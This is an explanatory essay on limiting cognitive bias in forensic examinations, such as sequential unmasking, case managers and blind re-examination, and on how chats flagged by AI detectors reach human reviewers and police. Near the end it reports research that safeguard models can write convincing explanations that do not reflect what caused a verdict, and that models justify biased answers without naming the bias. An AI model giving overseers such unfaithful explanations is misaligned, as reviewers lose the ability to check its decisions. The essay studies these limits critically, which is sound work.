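The last step is the main difference from the 2008 proposal, which let analysts change anything as long as they wrote it down. Dror and colleagues objected that a written record makes a biased change easier to spot but doesn't prevent it. Green could have documented all his new readings of the Madrid mark and still declared a match.

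They didn't want to forbid revision, because the reference material can alert an examiner to a real mistake, such as a misread blurred ridge. They suggested several ways to limit revision instead. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, perhaps as a proportion of the whole analysis. It could let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. Or it could make the freedom to revise depend on how confident the examiner said they were at the start.

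The confidence rule is the most developed of these. An examiner might mark features green if certain, yellow if less certain and red if questionable. Changing a yellow or red judgement is fairly easy to justify, since the examiner had already marked it as tentative. Changing a green judgement calls for more scrutiny, such as a blind review by another examiner, and a laboratory could prohibit such changes altogether.

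In the DNA example, an analyst who had marked the 12 as "probably noise" in yellow could reconsider it after seeing Dick's profile and explain why. If the analyst had marked it in green, the laboratory could ask a colleague who had not seen Dick's profile to read the chart.

Examiners could get around this rule by marking everything as doubtful, which would leave them free to revise it all. As a partial safeguard, the letter suggests that many low-confidence judgements might call for several examiners to analyse the evidence independently and reach a consensus before anyone sees the reference material. An examiner who exaggerated doubt would therefore attract more scrutiny early on.

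### How far examiners revise, and whether the limits would work

Practitioners who like to move back and forth between two prints worry that a strict order will block legitimate second looks. Dror and colleagues reply that LSU permits second looks and restricts only what the examiner may change afterwards. How much this restriction would matter depends on how often good examiners need to revise.

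The experiment by Ulery and colleagues with 170 fingerprint examiners gives the most detailed answer. Besides the near-universal changes in declared matches, it recorded what happened when examiners reached other conclusions:

| True source and examiner's conclusion | Comparisons with a feature added or deleted | Features added, as a share of those first marked |
|---|---|---|
| Same finger, match | 90.3% | 21.1% |
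| Same finger, inconclusive | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger, wrongly excluded | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different finger, inconclusive | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Different finger, correctly excluded | 28.1% | 4.6% |

Even when examiners did not declare a match, they added far more features if the known print came from the same finger. They did not know which pairs these were, so the most likely explanation is that the matching print drew their attention to real details they had missed. This is good evidence against forbidding revision. It is less reassuring for close non-matches like Mayfield's print, because they can direct attention in much the same way.

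The experiment can't show how many of the changes the known print caused, because no comparison group looked at the mark a second time without the print, and some people would surely have noticed new features anyway. A panel of examiners reviewed a small sample of the changes and found most of them reasonable, but in a few cases a participant had marked features that nobody could have detected in the mark alone.

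Other research is mixed. Ulery and colleagues cite work by Dror and others in which people generally noted more features in a mark when a matching print was beside it, though much of the effect came from a subset of the marks. Ostrum's review describes a 2007 experiment with 48 forensic science students in which having a known print present made no difference.

The results also roughly indicate how the proposed limits would perform. In an average correct match, the examiner first marked about 17 features, then later added three or four and deleted one or two. In the one false match, the examiner also started with 17 features, but deleted 16, moved the other and added 13. A generous cap on changes would have stopped this examiner without affecting most of the others. But a cap would catch only some errors. Ulery and colleagues found that some correct matches also involved extensive changes,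 and they cite another study in which some false matches did not.

The rule against deletions looks weaker. It would have made the examiner keep the 16 original features, but the false match was based almost entirely on the 13 new ones, which the rule allows. In the Mayfield case, it might have stopped Green from reinterpreting his original points, but he could still have added the features that did not exist on Daoud's finger.

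The closest evidence on the confidence rule comes from maps on which the examiners coloured each part of the mark by clarity. In a "clear" area, they were certain of the location, presence and absence of every feature. The rule would have caught the false match, because that examiner deleted features from areas coloured green, which counted as clear. But examiners changed features in clear areas in 72% of all declared matches, and nearly all declared matches were correct. A laboratory that prohibited such changes would have interfered with most of its correct matches, and a laboratory that sent all these cases to blind review would have needed many more examiners.

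The true burden may be smaller, because the participants were using unfamiliar software, many were used to marking only a few features at first, and nothing limited their later changes. Examiners who knew they would have to justify revisions might look more carefully the first time. The average clarity rating from several examiners predicted changes slightly better than an examiner's own rating. This supports the suggestion in the 2015 letter that several people should assess difficult evidence before the comparison.

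Ulery and colleagues propose checking examiners as well as individual changes. The examiner who made the false match deleted 7.5 features per comparison, against a median of 0.7, and kept none of the original features in 16 of 22 comparisons. A laboratory could have noticed this habit before it led to an error.

Requiring examiners to record features in detail may also affect their decisions. Examiners judged some marks good enough to rule a person out but not good enough to declare a match. When they compared these marks with a print from the same finger, they declared a match anyway in 26% of cases. In an earlier study that did not require them to mark features, the figure was 1.8%. For pairs of prints used in both studies, the figures were 24% and 3%. Ulery and colleagues suspect that marking corresponding features led examiners to see more potential for a match. These matches were correct,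 but nobody knows whether a recording requirement would also produce more false matches among close look-alikes, so the finding undermines the claim that the requirement has virtually no drawbacks.

### What examiners need to know, and why LSU is not blinding

Another objection is that examiners do poor work when they know too little. Thompson took this objection seriously in his 2011 article. Keith Inman and Norah Rudin, two forensic scientists, had described laboratories that ran useless or even harmful tests because the analysts misunderstood the case, and they once urged analysts to learn as much as possible about each case. Both later signed the 2008 letter, which addressed the problem by giving all the facts of the case to the case manager, who chooses the tests and passes on facts that bear on the analysis, such as the surface a stain came from.

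Thompson thinks a forensic scientist is best compared to a specialist who interprets scans for a doctor. Some practitioners instead compare themselves to the doctor, who considers a patient's whole history. Thompson replies that a doctor makes the final diagnosis, whereas a forensic scientist gives one piece of evidence to a court that will also hear the rest. In one study he cites, specialists reading heart ultrasound scans raised many more false alarms when they had the patient's other clinical information. Reviewers of flagged prompts could be in either position. A reviewer who makes the final decision eventually needs all the relevant information, while one who independently checks the detector is more like the specialist.

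Thompson cites research showing that people often don't know what has influenced them. He was answering others who had told him that a professional with integrity can simply disregard irrelevant information. In one experiment, shoppers comparing four pairs of socks tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right, but they denied that position had mattered and credited the quality of the socks. If examiners are no better at detecting such influences, an instruction to ignore a confession or a detector's verdict will not be enough.

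LSU overlaps with blinding, since an examiner in the first stage of LSU is blind to the reference material, and some writers treat the two as the same. But blinding normally keeps information from a person for the whole task, as in blind verification, while LSU delays relevant information until the examiner needs it and then sets rules for how the examiner may use it. Dror and colleagues distinguish LSU from tools that prevent exposure altogether.

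The difference matters because the 2015 version of LSU doesn't keep a confession or a criminal record from the examiner. A laboratory needs a case manager or something similar for that. In a review queue, a company could delay the parts of a detector's explanation that help the reviewer understand the prompt, such as the meaning of a slang word, and, if it wanted an independent check, withhold the verdict and confidence level entirely.

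## The expanded procedure and its use in laboratories

The 2015 rules suit an examiner who compares two items, such as a mark and a suspect's fingerprint. Many forensic specialists don't make such comparisons. A pathologist deciding how a person died may have no reference material to put aside, but still learns about the body, the medical history and the police account in some order. In 2021 Dror and Jeff Kukucka, a psychologist at Towson University in Maryland, published an expanded version of the procedure, LSU-E, for any forensic task.

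Under LSU-E, examiners start with the evidence. Crime-scene investigators, for example, would look at the scene before anyone told them what the police thought had happened. The laboratory withholds irrelevant information and releases the rest in an order it has chosen in advance.

### Three criteria for the order

The order in which examiners receive information depends on its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) defines biasing power as how strongly information might dispose an examiner towards a particular conclusion. Information is objective if it means much the same to everybody, whatever their beliefs or knowledge, and relevant if it is essential to the task. Examiners should first receive whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. Dror and Kukucka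 would therefore generally put a video of an event before an eyewitness's account of it, and a sober witness's statement before a drunk one's.

They also expected a fixed order to reduce noise, the random variation between examiners or between one examiner's decisions on different days. Two pathologists who read the same file in different orders may form different first impressions and interpret the rest accordingly. A common order would remove that source of disagreement.

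This is plausible, but the usual evidence of noise doesn't test it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite the study in which fingerprint examiners contradicted themselves about 10% of the time. That study did not vary the order of information, so the inconsistency must have had other causes. A common order could also lead examiners to agree on the wrong answer if they all start from the same misleading item.

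### The worksheet, filled in for a burglary

Laboratories at first had to work out for themselves how to apply LSU-E. Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet to help them. Ideally, a case manager or intake officer completes an entry for each piece of information before the examiner sees any of it. Each entry covers:

1. The information, such as a suspect's fingerprint.
2. Its source, such as a police email or a database.
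3. A rating from 1 to 5 on each of the three criteria.
4. The reasons for the ratings, and any comments.
5. A plan for limiting the bias, such as delaying or removing the information.

Low ratings are better on all three scales. A 5 means that the information is highly biasing, highly subjective or irrelevant to the task.

The entries below are for the invented burglary in which police lifted a smudged mark from a window frame and the suspect confessed. Suppose that a database search also ranked the suspect's print first and that a colleague has already declared a match. All the ratings except those for the shape of the frame are ones that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for each type of information.

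| Information | Source | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smudged mark | Window frame | 1 | 5 | 1 | Analyse and document first |
| Frame is curved | Scene notes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Supply with the mark |
| Suspect's print | Police | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reveal after the analysis |
| Rank in the search | Database | 4 | 4 | 3 | Reveal after a first decision |
| Colleague's conclusion | Laboratory | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |
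| Confession | Police email | 5 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |

The case manager might explain the confession's ratings by writing that it points strongly towards a match but doesn't change the ridges on either print. Handling the database rank takes more work. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that another analyst run the search and shuffle the candidates. The examiner compares them, reaches a decision, and only then sees the ranks and similarity scores. An examiner who changes the decision at that point has to document and justify the change.

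Laboratories may also set cut-off scores above which an examiner never sees the information. Quigley-McBride and colleagues don't specify the values, but using the same cut-off for every scale would withhold too much. In the burglary case, if the laboratory withheld everything that scored 4 or 5 on any scale, the examiner would lose not only the confession and the colleague's conclusion but also the suspect's print and the mark itself. A cut-off on irrelevance alone would remove only the confession and the colleague's conclusion. High biasing power is a reason to delay information, but it doesn't by itself justify withholding something the examiner needs.

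A detector's verdict on a flagged prompt resembles two entries in the table. It comes from software, like the database rank (suggested irrelevance rating 3), and it is an earlier opinion on the same material, like the colleague's conclusion (suggested rating 5). The higher rating is the better guide for a company that wants an independent check on its detector.

The worksheet is less useful to an examiner working alone. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, the research centre that funded the worksheet, recommends using LSU-E at any point in an examiner's work, though preferably before the examiner receives the information. But a lone examiner has to read a confession to rate it, so the worksheet can record the exposure but can't prevent it.

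Such a record should show when examiners learned each piece of information. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list Mayfield's place on an FBI watch list among the things that could have biased his identification, but the examiners learned about his background only after they had matched the prints.

### When the criteria conflict

Some information is both essential and highly biasing, and the worksheet has no formula for weighing the ratings against each other. Experts may also disagree about the ratings. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse in a fictional case. The file contained a video of the child's police interview, a word-for-word transcript and a statement from the suspect.

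Nineteen of the psychologists would start with the transcript, then watch the video and read the suspect's statement last. Sixteen would watch the video first, then read the transcript and the statement, the order that Otgaar and colleagues derive from LSU-E. Those who preferred to start with the video considered it the original and most accurate evidence, so they were in effect giving priority to objectivity. Some of the others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them, which amounts to giving priority to biasing power.

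Research can settle some of these disagreements. Otgaar and colleagues cite evidence that people find children most credible when the children appear sad, and that this effect is equally strong in transcripts, audio and video. If so, reading the transcript first would do little to prevent this effect.

George Floyd died in Minneapolis in 2020 after a police officer knelt on his neck for about nine minutes, and a video of it circulated widely. The pathologist declined to watch the video before performing the autopsy, saying that this would avoid bias. Dror and Kukucka used the case as an example of how delaying information can impede an investigation. Michael Freeman and Ellen Strömmer, researchers at Maastricht University, agreed in their *Letter to the Editor re* (2021), arguing that the events before a sudden death in custody are the starting point for an autopsy and that nobody should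 hide them at any stage.

In this case, the body alone was poor evidence of how the person died. It showed no obvious airway injury of the kind strangulation causes, and the fentanyl and heart disease it did show suggested other explanations. The delay also carried a risk absent from fingerprint work, because a pathologist who learns too late what to look for can't start the autopsy over.

Freeman and Strömmer propose a thought experiment for separating essential facts from biasing ones. The investigator keeps the events the same but changes the people, such as by imagining a muscular black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman in handcuffs. If the conclusion changes, the people's identities were influencing it. The nine minutes of restraint should affect the conclusion about Floyd's cause of death, but his build and the officer's occupation should not.

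Experts also dispute what counts as relevant. Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) describes a field divided over this question since 2022, when sixteen forensic scientists from six countries published the Sydney Declaration. The question is difficult partly because relevance depends on the task. A confession is irrelevant to whether two prints match, but it may help an investigator decide which rooms to search for more prints.

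### Case managers and blind second examinations

Thompson (2018), in *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, studied three ways of managing information in handwriting and bloodstain analysis: sequential unmasking, which LSU-E builds on; the case manager model, which the 2008 letter on DNA testing proposed; and blind re-examination, in which a second examiner repeats the key judgements without the potentially biasing information.

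| Approach | What the first examiner knows | Who else takes part | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSU-E | Relevant information, in a set order | Ideally, someone who screens the file | Paperwork at each stage |
| Case manager | Only what the analysis requires | A manager who knows the whole case | A qualified person's time |
| Blind re-examination | Possibly everything | A second examiner who knows only what the analysis requires | A second analysis |

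A laboratory can use all three approaches, because they solve different problems. A case manager can keep a confession from the examiner but eventually has to hand over the suspect's print, and LSU-E controls when that happens. Blind re-examination gives the laboratory a second opinion to compare with the first, which may reveal a biased judgement, but it does not protect the first examiner from bias.

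*Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a Dutch police fingerprint unit where one examiner learns the context of a case, assesses the quality of the mark and decides how much effort the search deserves. The search software then shows the other examiners little more than a case number, a mark number and the unit that entered the mark. Those examiners don't work on cases from their own region.

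The context helps the unit decide how much effort to put into each mark. A mark in blood in the hallway outside a flat where an assault took place may reveal more about the attacker than one on the inside of the front door, so the unit puts more effort into it. But the examiner who assesses the mark's quality also knows the context, and could judge it more generously because the case seems important. Under LSU-E, the examiner would rate the quality first and learn the context afterwards.

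The best evidence for blind re-examination comes from firearms work, where examiners decide whether a particular gun fired a bullet or cartridge case. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* describes the only study of how verification affects these decisions, which used real European casework. The odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. If informed examiners disagreed in 2% of cases, for instance, blind examiners would disagree in about 9%. The difference was greater when the first examiner had higher professional status than the second.

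This is strong evidence that knowing a colleague's answer encourages agreement. It doesn't show which examiner was right when they disagreed, because the correct answer in casework is rarely known. Proficiency tests do have known answers. In one, a participant who wrongly declared a match reported that a colleague had verified it. The colleague knew the participant's conclusion and agreed "without any further discussion".

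Repeating every analysis is expensive, so laboratories may repeat only some. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that managers at the Houston Forensic Science Center began choosing one firearms case a month for blind verification in November 2015. At that rate, a laboratory whose examiners disagreed in 5% of cases would find a disagreement about once every 20 months. One case a month may be enough to deter carelessness, but it is too few to measure how often examiners err.

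### What happened when investigators saw the autopsy first

The clearest test of whether the order of information matters in a task without a comparison comes from death investigation. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) recruited 252 people through a professional association of American medical examiners for *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*. Participants received four cases, each involving a single gunshot wound, and had to classify each death as suicide, homicide, accident, natural or undetermined.

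All participants saw the same autopsy photographs. Some also received a story and scene photographs that suggested suicide, while others received versions that suggested homicide. Within each group, some saw the autopsy photographs first and the rest started with the story. Participants gave a decision after each stage and couldn't change the first one later.

The stories had a very large effect on final decisions. Participants given the suicide stories decided on suicide 153 times and homicide 25 times, while those given the homicide stories decided on suicide 10 times and homicide 181 times.

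If an early judgement based on the autopsy protected people from the story, participants who saw the autopsy first should have followed the story less often. The published counts show the opposite:

| Story suggested | Seen first | Final decisions that followed the story | Undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | Autopsy | 94 of 138 (68%) | 17% |
| Suicide | Story | 59 of 132 (45%) | 33% |
| Homicide | Autopsy | 99 of 124 (80%) | 9% |
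| Homicide | Story | 82 of 140 (59%) | 32% |

The difference is in the same direction in all four cases, for both kinds of story. Participants seem to have given more weight to whatever they saw last. Almost half of the possible final decisions are missing because people skipped questions or dropped out, which may have affected the size of the difference.

Dror and colleagues emphasise changes between the two stages, reporting a rate of change of 45.4% when the story came second and 16.3% when it came first. They calculated these rates from group totals, in which changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the rates don't give the share of participants who changed their minds.

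Following the story was not necessarily a mistake. In the homicide version of one case, police officers shot a woman who had begun to raise a gun. In the suicide version, they heard a single shot after she had hidden behind a car. A sensible investigator would reach different conclusions from these accounts. The researchers had written the stories to suggest one conclusion or the other, so they had no correct answers to measure accuracy against.

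The experiment also shows why agreement between examiners is a poor substitute for accuracy. In the second case, the 67 participants who judged the autopsy photographs first were split almost evenly between suicide, homicide and undetermined. After reading the suicide story, 33 of 35 chose suicide, and after reading the homicide story, 25 of 31 chose homicide. The stories greatly reduced disagreement within each group but pushed the groups towards opposite answers.

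In other tasks, the first item has had a strong influence. Otgaar and colleagues cite an experiment in which students estimated the likelihood of a military attack. An expert's report that an attack was coming raised their estimates when it came first. They also cite research in which students who gave a tentative verdict in a trial tended to stick to it. An early judgement can therefore become an anchor, and whether this helps or harms depends on whether the judgement is sound.

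### Evidence that LSU-E would make casework more accurate

These experiments show that order can change decisions, but not that the order LSU-E recommends leads to more correct ones. The gunshot experiment also did not test the full procedure, since participants did not have to document their observations or justify changing their minds.

The wider research has similar gaps. The Open University's *CSI* notes that some studies of context in forensic work were very small, some had no control group and some did not measure accuracy. It adds that context doesn't always lead to errors, partly because a suspect's prints are more likely than not to match those at the scene. Context can therefore help an examiner reach the right answer, but Thompson's criminalist's paradox still applies if a court treats the result as independent evidence.

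A proper trial would mix test cases with known answers into ordinary casework and randomly assign them to examiners who do or don't use LSU-E. If examiners normally made mistakes in 4% of test cases and LSU-E halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 1,100 test cases under each procedure to detect the improvement reliably, and few laboratories could manage that many alone.

The lack of such a trial also matters in court. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures for limiting bias. They suggest that a completed worksheet could help jurors judge an expert's reliability. The worksheet would also help a defence lawyer find out what the examiner knew. But if jurors treat it as evidence of accuracy, they will be relying on a benefit that researchers have not yet measured.

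### Adoption, time and staffing

Quigley-McBride and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a growing number of laboratories used LSU but few had published accounts of how they did it. The accounts they cite come from specialists in insects, firearms and bloodstains.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica*, document examiners at the country's national forensic laboratory have since combined LSU with training and blind proficiency tests, in which examiners don't know that a case is a test. The laboratory's scientists published their account in December 2024. Blind tests are a good way to find errors, but a laboratory that introduces several measures together can't easily tell which one helped.

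In England and Wales, a statutory code governs forensic work for criminal cases. The second version, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), replaced the first on 2 October 2025, according to Digital Forensics Magazine's *Forensic Science Regulator Statutory Code of Practice, Version 2 (May 2025)* (2025). The regulator's detailed guidance on bias, the *Cognitive bias appendix*, sets out a general process for managing it, with separate roles for the investigating officer, the scientist who first analyses the evidence and the forensic expert. Managing bias is a wider aim than adopting LSU-E, and a laboratory could pursue it with case managers or blind checks instead.

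Crime-scene work has changed less, although it was one of the reasons for expanding the procedure. *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a scoping review, found no current guidelines on what investigators should learn before they examine a scene. Dutch forensic team leaders acknowledged that it is hard to keep an open mind once somebody has labelled an incident a particular crime, but they still relied on investigators to be objective. The review also concludes that it is unclear how investigators could apply LSU-E at a scene.

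Published figures for staff time are scarce. Quigley-McBride and colleagues expect staff to be able to use the worksheet after a short training session, and recommend one shared document per case so that people don't enter the same information twice. In a hypothetical laboratory with 2,000 cases a year, spending ten minutes on the worksheet for each case would take about 330 hours, or a fifth of a full-time post. A two-hour blind re-examination of every case would take 4,000 hours, or more than two posts. Even with the worksheet, keeping information from an examiner requires a second person, which is a serious obstacle for a laboratory with only one or two specialists in a field.

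## How flagged chats reach human reviewers at AI companies

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a chat in which a ChatGPT user describes a plan for violence may pass from a detector to a reviewer, then to investigators and finally to the police.

### From the detector to the police

OpenAI's detectors examine both what users write and how they behave. Some are classifiers, and others check material against blocklists or compare files with known harmful files. OpenAI also uses reasoning models, which work through a text before producing a result and so could readily supply a written explanation. Some warning signs appear only over a long conversation or across several conversations, so a flag may concern many messages.

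Trained staff then assess the flagged chat together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. OpenAI involves people because a detector may pick up a worrying signal without fully capturing the user's intent. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or ask for a more detailed review.

If the user has committed a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Staff investigate a small number of cases further, assessing the risk against structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't named a target, a weapon and a time.

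These flexible criteria make sense, because few people who plan an attack will describe it in full to a chatbot. But the most serious decision then depends on interpreting ambiguous text, where irrelevant information tends to have the most influence.

Earlier judgments may also influence people at later stages. An investigator knows that a reviewer considered the case serious, much as John Massey knew that a colleague had already matched Mayfield's print. OpenAI writes that it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome", but doesn't say whether the person handling an appeal knows the reasons for the original decision. If everyone who handles a case has read the same explanation, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

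People also read ChatGPT conversations for reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes, from leaked documents, a project in which workers read users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models.

### More than 200 referrals, out of an unknown number of flags

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI stated in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026", or slightly more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI also didn't say how many conversations the referrals came from. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), the post contains no figures for banned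 accounts, paused accounts or chats that ChatGPT ended.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. Neither those two cases nor the total number of referrals shows how often the other referrals were justified.

Reports about child safety are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, between January and June 2026. That is about 21,000 a month, compared with roughly 70 police referrals a month in the third quarter. The difference is partly because American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material but have much more discretion over whether to report a threatening conversation.

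The number of flags matters because serious threats are rare. Suppose that 100 chats in a million contain a real threat, and that a detector catches 90 of them but also flags one in every thousand harmless chats. Reviewers would receive about 1,090 flags, of which only 8% would be right. If each flag came with a written explanation, about 1,000 explanations would describe a violation that did not exist. If reviewers upheld half of the false flags, as in the invented example with explanations, they would wrongly uphold about 500. OpenAI's detectors may do much better or worse, but no one can tell from the published figures.

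Violations that never reach a reviewer are even harder to count. OpenAI may alert a teenager's parents when its system and its reviewers detect signs of acute distress. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent's, and received no alerts. They could not tell whether the detector had missed the chats or a reviewer had dismissed them.

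OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The reports will cover how the company trains its systems to detect and respond to harm, with anonymised examples and some data. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful figure for judging the reviewers would be the share of flags they dismiss, ideally alongside the results of a blind second review.

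### What a referral can lead to

One of the two cases OpenAI linked to shows how much can depend on which parts of a conversation people see. A 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo faced accusations that he had used ChatGPT for two months to discuss killing his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. Rijo reports that OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man left custody on 13 August 2026 after 54 days, with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

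His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies. Without the replies, it can be hard to tell whether a sentence was a plan, a line of fiction or an answer to a hypothetical question. An explanation that quotes only the most alarming lines creates a similar problem for reviewers, although they can open the full chat.

Failing to act can also have terrible consequences. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had recorded her hobbies and the places she often visited. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none,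 so even in a case that led to a conviction, a reviewer could not take everything in the chat as fact.

### The reviewers' workload

OpenAI hasn't published how many reviewers it has or how long they spend on each chat. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) refers to "a small team" authorized to ban accounts. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group searching millions of messages cannot keep up with the disturbing content.

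These conditions make a written explanation attractive and its errors harder to catch. A reviewer with a long queue has a strong incentive to accept a plausible account of a long conversation, and one who has read distressing material all day may be glad not to read more.

Delays can also be serious. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who told Anthropic's chatbot Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle and that the company's chief executive was his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man later said he had been joking, and as of early September the police had not arrested him. It isn't clear how much of the delay came from the review itself.

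### What the reviewer sees first

In its April 2026 post, OpenAI lists the material that reviewers consider but not the order in which they see it. It also does not say whether reviewers see the chat alone or with a score, the name of the policy at issue, a summary or a written explanation.

Anthropic's process is no clearer. Brinsa describes a second case, in which a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office and later wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them because of their severity, and the company contacted the police. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Brinsa complains that he can't find a public description of who makes these decisions, how quickly they make them or what threshold they use, though he doesn't object to the referral itself.

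The phrase "because they were so severe" suggests that the detector or some other system had ranked the messages before anyone read them. It doesn't show that the reviewers saw the ranking, but they would know roughly what to expect just from seeing a message in an urgent queue. A company could therefore hide the score and the explanation and still reveal the detector's assessment.

OpenAI has the technology to write explanations for reviewers, since it already uses models to write about chats for other purposes. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that look for faults in its models' behaviour across millions of conversations, explain what went wrong and quote the evidence. ChatGPT also uses short safety summaries as context in sensitive conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations by OpenAI, these summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual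 accuracy. They were apparently better at identifying the dangerous subject than at getting every fact right. A summary like this could direct a reviewer to the right part of the chat but misreport what it says.

### How a safeguard model writes its explanation

A safeguard model is a detector built from a language model. Some safeguard models write their reasons before giving a verdict, while others give the verdict first and explain it only if asked. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares both designs with its own model, which reaches a verdict without writing anything and leaves the explanation to a second model.

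The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter versions. F1 is a score out of 100 that rises as a detector catches more violations and falls as it raises more false flags. The F1 shown is the average for three tasks: judging whether a request is harmful, whether the chatbot refused it and whether the reply is harmful.

| Model | Explanation written | Time to verdict | Extra time to explain | Average F1 |
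|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | Before the verdict | 792 ms | None | 83.95 |
| ThinkGuard | After the verdict | 38 ms | 1,453 ms | 78.55 |
| RealGuard | After the verdict, by a second model | 57 ms | 245 ms | 84.91 |

A language model that reasons in words feeds each word back into itself before choosing the next one. RealGuard instead feeds back its hidden state, a long list of numbers that people can't read. After each round, it calculates the probability that it has reasoned enough, and stops once that passes a threshold or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. The version in the table needs fewer than two rounds on average. If somebody asks for an explanation, the second model reads the chat and the hidden states and writes a short paragraph.

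With H for the hidden states, the two steps look like this:

verdict = G(chat, H)

explanation = D(task, chat, H)

G is the detector, and D is the model that writes the explanation. G doesn't use the explanation to reach its verdict, so the explanation can't have caused the verdict. D isn't given the verdict and has to infer it from the hidden states and the chat, and the design doesn't guarantee that it will do so correctly.

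D's training also favours one-sided explanations. Liu and colleagues had another language model shorten long written rationales. They gave that model the final labels and told it to keep only the sentences strictly necessary to support those labels. D then learned to produce text like the shortened versions. A sentence such as "the user may be a carer" would usually not support a harmful label, so D would have little reason to learn to write one.

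### Convincing explanations that do not show the cause

To test the explanations, Liu and colleagues had a language model judge whether each one was acceptable. It accepted 87.7% of those written for the largest version of RealGuard. People who checked a sample of 386 explanations agreed with the language model's judgement 94.8% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that most of the explanations make sense to a reader.

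That is not enough, because a reader can find an explanation convincing even if it was written without any information about what caused the verdict. In the same paper, the researchers trained another version of D that read the chat but never received the hidden states, so it had no information about how the detector reached its verdict. The language model still accepted 83.8% of its explanations, only about four percentage points fewer than when D had the hidden states.

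In the reverse test, D received the hidden states without the chat. The share of acceptable explanations fell to 59.0%, but the intended label was almost as easy to recover from the explanations as before, so D could still convey a verdict when it could not give good grounds for it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be useful without revealing the cause of a decision. In one of their examples, a fluent explanation supports an incorrect safety decision. For the carer who asks about medicine doses, such an explanation might state that the user asks how much would be fatal, mentions a relative and does not mention a doctor. All of this could be true of a harmless prompt. A reviewer who checked each statement against the prompt would find no mistake, even if the detector had actually reacted to the name of the drug.

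Writing the reasons before the verdict helps only partly. The reasons can then influence the verdict, but something they never mention may have influenced both. In a 2023 paper cited by Liu and colleagues, Miles Turpin and others demonstrated this by giving language models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, and justified their choices with plausible arguments that did not mention the pattern.

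Explanations can also leave out the words a reviewer most needs to see. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by a Google employee, cites research in which models often censored toxic expressions when explaining why a text was harmful. A reviewer who reads "the user employs a slur" can't tell whether the user was attacking somebody or quoting an insult they had received.

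### The case for giving reviewers explanations

Despite these weaknesses, Kath and colleagues favour explanations in human review. They argue that reviewers face too many cases and struggle to apply complicated policies consistently. A model can summarise a long thread and draft an explanation based on the policy, which they expect to make enforcement more consistent and give users clearer reasons when they appeal. They want the model to support the reviewer's judgement rather than replace it.

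A detector's explanation could make review much faster. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each chat can read 90 in a 7.5-hour day. If the explanation saved two minutes per chat, the same reviewer could read 150. For a small team with a constant backlog, this could mean finding a real threat in time to act. It could also spare reviewers from reading some of the most disturbing material.

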